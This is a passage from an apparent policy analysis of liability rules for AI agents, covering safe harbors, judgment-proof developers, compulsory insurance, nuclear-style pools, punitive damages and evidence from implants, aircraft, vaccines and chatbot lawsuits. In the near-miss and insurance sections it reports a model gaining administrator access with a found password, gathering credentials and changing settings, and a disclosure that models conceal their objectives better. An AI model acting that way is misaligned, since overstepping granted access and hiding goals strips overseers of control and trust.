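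The doubts about product liability seem weaker for AI agents than for cars or drugs. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's trial results before a new drug can go on sale, but it signaled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah's refill pilot. Bad publicity works only if people learn which agent failed, and it does little to protect strangers who buy nothing from the developer. The concern about legal costs still applies to AI agents, but it doesn't clearly favor negligence. Strict liability brings more lawsuits, but each negligence suit tends to cost more because the parties have to argue about whether the defendant took enough care, and Shavell concludes that either rule could cost more overall.

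Other scholars reject a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song". In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation based on the use and the kind of harm. Logue proposes a federal compensation scheme, modeled on workers' compensation, for some AI injuries. It would pay victims fixed benefits without a trial and replace their state tort claims. For financial and legal AI, Logue would mostly keep existing tort and fiduciary law, with strict liability for failures to carry out a task correctly.

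A mixed approach fits the three examples better than any single rule. The case for strict liability is strongest for strangers such as the server's owner in example C, who can neither bargain with the developer nor avoid its agent. Even there, strict liability would achieve little unless it also covered financial losses. The firm in example B can compare products and keep backups, so better information and a fair contract might help it as much as a change in tort law. The patient in example A is a customer but can hardly judge an agent's error rate, so the patient's position is closer to the stranger's. Under a mixed approach, however, lawyers would argue over which category each new use belongs to, much as they now argue over what counts as a product.

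### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a published standard. Lummis's proposal, for example, would protect developers that publish design specifications and a model card. Existing law gives companies less protection. Under the 1998 Restatement, complying with a safety regulation counts in the maker's favor, but a jury can still find the product defective.

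The main argument for a safe harbor is that it gives developers certainty. If the standard in the example requires the $1 million program, a developer that completes it knows that no jury will later hold it liable for skipping the $2.5 million one. Specialists write the standard once, so judges in fifty states don't each have to work out which safety methods are worth their cost.

A safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Under full strict liability, it saves a compliant developer $2 million a year in damages. If the economic loss rule excludes 90 percent of the harm, a developer that spends nothing on safety owes only $500,000, so it will not spend $1 million to qualify. A legislature that wants developers to use a safe harbor therefore has to make them liable for enough harm to justify the expense of qualifying.

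It also has to choose the right standard. Suppose a developer could qualify by spending $100,000 on documents that prevent only 20 failures. Even under full strict liability, it would buy the documents and do nothing more. The remaining 480 failures would leave victims with $4.8 million a year in uncompensated losses. A model card could have this weakness because describing an agent's faults does not fix them, though the description may help a doctor decide when to distrust the agent.

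*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that bear on whether regulation or the threat of lawsuits will control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their agents than any regulator does, which favors liability over a fixed safety standard. One argument for a standard is that victims often cannot trace the harm to a particular agent, so its developer may escape being sued.

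Dickinson also warns that large technology companies tend to shape the regulations meant to restrain them, and that agencies are slow to revise those regulations afterward. A safe harbor written for this year's models could still protect developers after the methods it requires have stopped working. An expiry date would limit that risk, as would a weaker protection, such as a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could overcome by showing that the developer knew of a better, inexpensive safeguard.

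Even a well-chosen standard gives a developer no reason to exceed it, so the $500,000 of research in the example would again go unfunded. A narrower safe harbor might do more good. It could leave developers liable for injuries but stop plaintiffs from using a company's own risk research against it, if the company published the results promptly. That would address Ramakrishnan's concern about developers that prefer not to look for dangers. Some victims would lose valuable evidence, though they would need it less under strict liability. Megan Garcia, for example, would have lost such evidence if her lawyers had been unable to cite research by Google's employees.

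## Insolvency, insurance and the record of other industries

The usual economic argument for liability assumes that a company can pay for the harm it causes. An AI developer may not be able to, because a single failure could cause damage worth more than everything the developer owns. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and the threat of damages does not fully deter it.

### A precaution that the developer declines

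Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, for example by shutting down payment systems across a country. The developer can pay at most $10 billion. A precaution costing $30 million would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $50 million |
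| Expected damages the developer pays | $10 million | $5 million |

The precaution saves society an expected $50 million, well above its cost, but saves the developer only $5 million. Under strict liability the developer would not take it, even if every victim sued and the courts made no mistakes.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) develops the theory that people who cannot pay a judgment in full take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

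Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. In the example, a developer under strict liability would buy the precaution only if it could pay more than $60 billion, since halving the risk would then save it more than $30 million. Under negligence the threshold is $30 billion, because a developer that takes the precaution avoids all liability. A developer that could pay $40 billion would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, and one that could pay only $10 billion would not take it under either rule.

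Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses this ranking for precautions that cost money instead of effort. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that victims can no longer collect money a company has spent on safety, so safety is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. But the effect shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. Here, the developer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the $30 million to victims anyway. That makes the precaution only $15,000 cheaper, so Shavell's original ranking holds.

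The largest developers have more money than the one in the example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, enough on paper to pay for the whole disaster, but he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that missing some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others.

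In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first, and injured people usually share what is left with the other creditors. If $131 billion remained for victims claiming $100 billion and suppliers claiming $300 billion, the victims would receive about $33 billion. Putting victims ahead of lenders would help the victims and give lenders a reason to ask about safety before they lend. It would do little for the victims of a startup that builds an agent on another company's model and has few assets.

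### Making developers buy insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A policy covering the full $100 billion would cost the developer at least $100 million, and $90 million of that would go toward covering losses it could never have paid on its own.

A legislature could require developers to buy liability insurance. If the insurer can check whether a developer has taken a $30 million precaution, it can cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the developer will take the precaution to get the discount. If the insurer cannot check, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured developer gains nothing by being careful. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can then be worse than requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets.

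Some evidence of this comes from driving. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. They found that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care.

An insurer can easily verify that a refill agent shows a confirmation screen or that a coding agent cannot reach the backups, but it would have much more trouble judging whether training has given a model a hidden tendency to break rules. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If the developer cannot measure the risk, an insurer is unlikely to price it well.

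Compulsory insurance can also keep useful companies out of the market. A startup might be unable to afford the premium even if its agent's benefits exceed its expected harm. Shavell finds that the best level of required coverage may therefore be lower than the full harm. But in the example, a lower requirement does little to improve safety unless the insurance and the developer's assets together exceed $60 billion.

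### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been reducing cover for AI risk in their ordinary policies while selling small amounts of it separately. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

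An insurer can cover house fires because few of its customers have one in the same week. If thousands of businesses run agents on the same model, a fault in that model can hit them all on the same day.

The new policies are narrower. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Insurance should improve safety when it is arranged this way, because the insurer looks at the precautions first. Such policies are better suited to losses like a wrong refill or a deleted database than to a national disaster.

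The exclusions could leave more deployers judgment-proof. If the clinic's policy in example A no longer covers AI, the patient has more reason to sue the developer.

Anthropic made the most direct statement about insuring a catastrophe in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted to the securities regulator on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic kept the warning in its amended filing of November 10, which Irreplaceable Education Fund cites in its lawsuit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also said that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such an incident.

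Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. Anthropic also disclosed that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

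Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised some business partners unlimited reimbursement for certain claims.

### A pool like nuclear power's

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might have. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today the act requires the operator of each large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion for about 95 reactors. The operators owe nothing above that amount, and Congress would decide whether to help the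 remaining victims.

The pool pays victims more than one bankrupt operator could. It also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, since they all pay when one has an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry created an institute that inspects its members' plants.

The cap weakens the incentive to take precautions. If AI developers had a $16 billion pool, the $30 million precaution in the example would reduce their expected payments by only $8 million, so they would still decline it. An individual developer would save even less, because its rivals would pay much of the damages. Nuclear operators also need a license and have to satisfy a federal regulator, so their safety does not depend on liability alone.

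An AI pool would have far fewer members. If six developers had to cover the full $100 billion, each would owe almost $17 billion for a disaster that one of them caused. They would want to inspect each other's models before agreeing to that, but they are competitors with secrets to protect. A developer in another country could release an open-weight model without joining the pool.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

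Weil has proposed charging developers for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. If an AI system causes harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

Suppose the weakness behind the $100 billion risk also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a near miss, such as a break-in that does $10 million of damage and almost shuts down a payment system. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, of which the developer can expect to pay $10 million. To make the developer bear the other $90 million, the court would have to award $4.5 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, since $4.5 billion divided by 50 is $90 million. If the precaution halves the chance of both events, the developer saves $45 million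 in expected punitive damages and $5 million in expected ordinary damages. The total equals the $50 million society gains, so the developer buys the precaution.

This works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were below about 1 in 110, the award would have to exceed $10 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. If there were no warning incidents, a court would have nothing to punish before the disaster happened.

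The court would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Mills describes one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which a model gained system administrator access with a password it had found, collected more credentials and changed settings. A plaintiff could call that a near miss, and Anthropic could answer that it found no evidence of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether the chance of something much worse was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the award would differ a thousandfold.

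Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The punitive award in the example is 450 times the compensatory damages. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, but business groups are already fighting a much smaller ratio in *Benavides*.

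Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating their own models, and the prospect of a $4.5 billion penalty would strengthen that worry. Anthropic, for example, found its break-ins by searching its own records. A legislature could reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly, but that would also reduce the incentive to prevent the incident.

### Does liability chill innovation?

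Studies of other industries have measured innovation more often than safety, and their results depend on how large the liability was and who faced it.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) combined insurance data on product liability with data on manufacturers' research spending in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent. At very high levels, it lowered research spending. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over bad designs. But Viscusi and Moore could not randomly assign liability, and companies with novel products may both spend more on research and face more claims. They also did not measure whether the research made products safer.

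Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found a large chilling effect in medical implants. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants using Teflon supplied by the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed in many patients, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. Women with silicone breast implants also sued the suppliers of the silicone. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

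Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, and found that implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others. The comparison is fairly convincing because the lawsuits began suddenly and mostly involved implants, while the other devices were subject to similar regulation and demand. Patents are only a proxy for useful inventions, though, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous.

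The same thing could happen in the supply chain for AI agents. In example A, a judgment-proof company could build the refill assistant, injure patients and close, leaving the patients to sue the model's developer. If that developer earns $200 a month from the assistant, it may decide that medical customers are not worth the risk. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability, unless they also made or sold the implant or failed to meet the agreed specifications. That rule would be harder to justify for AI models, because a model largely determines what the agent does, while Teflon did not determine how the implant worked. The largest developers also depend on selling access to their models, so giving up most of their customers would cost them more than giving up implants cost DuPont.

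### Small aircraft and careful owners

American makers of small aircraft produced almost 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally bars claims against the maker once a plane is 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, then started again. Liability was probably not the only cause of the slump, since buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes.

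Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared accident rates for planes on either side of the 18-year age limit and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14 percent once the maker was no longer liable. They also found signs that owners and pilots had become more careful. They attribute the drop to people taking more precautions when they can no longer expect compensation from the maker.

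This study provides the best evidence of the group that liability can make accidents more likely, but little evidence about whether liability improves designs. The maker of an 18-year-old plane cannot redesign it. The study therefore shows what happens when the maker can do little more to prevent accidents but the owner still can.

An AI developer can keep updating its agents, so removing its liability would remove an incentive to fix their faults. The finding applies better to deployers, such as the firm in example B, which could keep backups. The patient in example A can take few precautions and already has plenty of reasons to avoid an overdose.

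The 1994 act also restarts the 18-year period for each new part. If Congress gave AI developers a similar cut-off, frequent updates would raise the question of whether each new version restarts the period.

### Vaccines before and after 1986

Liability can raise the price and reduce the supply of a product that benefits people who do not buy it, as it did with vaccines. In the early 1980s parents began suing the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage. By the middle of the decade, makers faced more than 200 suits a year. The price of a dose rose from 37 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and the manufacturer attributed $8 of the 1986 price to liability. Some makers left the market, and in late 1984 the government recommended postponing booster doses because supplies were short.

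The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue, and they don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the act bars design defect claims against vaccine makers.

Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied this act together with two other policies that made vaccines more profitable, a recommendation to vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu shots. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold compared with trials for other diseases. That figure covers all three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits. The shortage and the price rise are more direct evidence that liability was driving companies out of the vaccine market.

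Vaccines continued to become safer after the act reduced manufacturers' liability. In the 1990s American children switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which Japan had used since 1981. The threat of design lawsuits therefore can't have been the only pressure to improve vaccines. But the Food and Drug Administration reviews each vaccine before sale, and government advisers decide which ones to recommend. An AI developer given the same protection without comparable review would have much less reason to improve its product.

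Vaccines also protect people who never receive them. Some AI agents benefit people who don't use them too, but an agent that buys household goods has no comparable public benefit. A compensation fund would suit AI injuries that are easy to recognize and value, but not a break-in, where someone would still have to decide which costs to compensate and which agent caused them.

### Faster releases and foreign rivals

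AI developers work on much shorter schedules than aircraft or vaccine makers. The verdict in *Benavides* came six years after the crash. If a case over an AI agent took as long, the developer would have replaced the model many times before the verdict. The prospect of owing damages could still influence the developer from the start, but the court's explanation of what the developer should have done would come too late to guide the next several models.

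Short schedules also make it easier to respond. DuPont could not easily make Teflon safe for a jaw, so it left the market. A developer can often add a dose limit to a refill agent within days, which makes a complete withdrawal less likely than it was for implants, at least where a simple safeguard exists.

Foreign competition could also weaken liability. A foreign developer that sells to American customers can face the same lawsuits as an American one, as foreign carmakers do. But a court may have trouble collecting from a company with no American assets, and anyone can download an open-weight model without buying anything. If customers switched to such models to save money, stricter liability could move business away from the developers that can pay. None of the studies measured this effect. Switching would be less attractive if the deployer remained liable, because it could no longer pass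 the loss to a solvent supplier.

### Changes to chatbots after lawsuits

The most direct evidence about AI comes from chatbot companies that changed their products soon after families sued them. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors within a day of Megan Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024. In December 2024, days after two more families sued, it described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which it introduced in March 2025. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

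OpenAI moved about as fast. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company on August 26, 2025. A week later OpenAI said parental controls would arrive within a month, and it released them on September 29.

These changes match the plaintiffs' complaints, which suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the dates alone are weaker evidence than they look. Engineers rarely design and test a safety feature in one day, so Character Technologies must have started on some of its October 2024 changes before Garcia sued. It may have expected a lawsuit, or it may have known about the risk. OpenAI had more time to react to its lawsuit, but it may also have been responding to the front-page coverage that began on the first day, or to the inquiry into several chatbot companies that the Federal Trade Commission opened two weeks later.

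When Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted a law on companion chatbots. Companies have reasons not to say that a lawsuit they are still fighting changed their behavior, so the company's explanation doesn't rule out that the litigation contributed to the ban.

Meta's experience suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce similar changes. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The Reuters report also prompted a Senate investigation. To separate the effect of lawsuits from that of bad press, a researcher would need to check whether companies that were sued changed sooner or did more than companies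 that received similar coverage but faced less legal risk.
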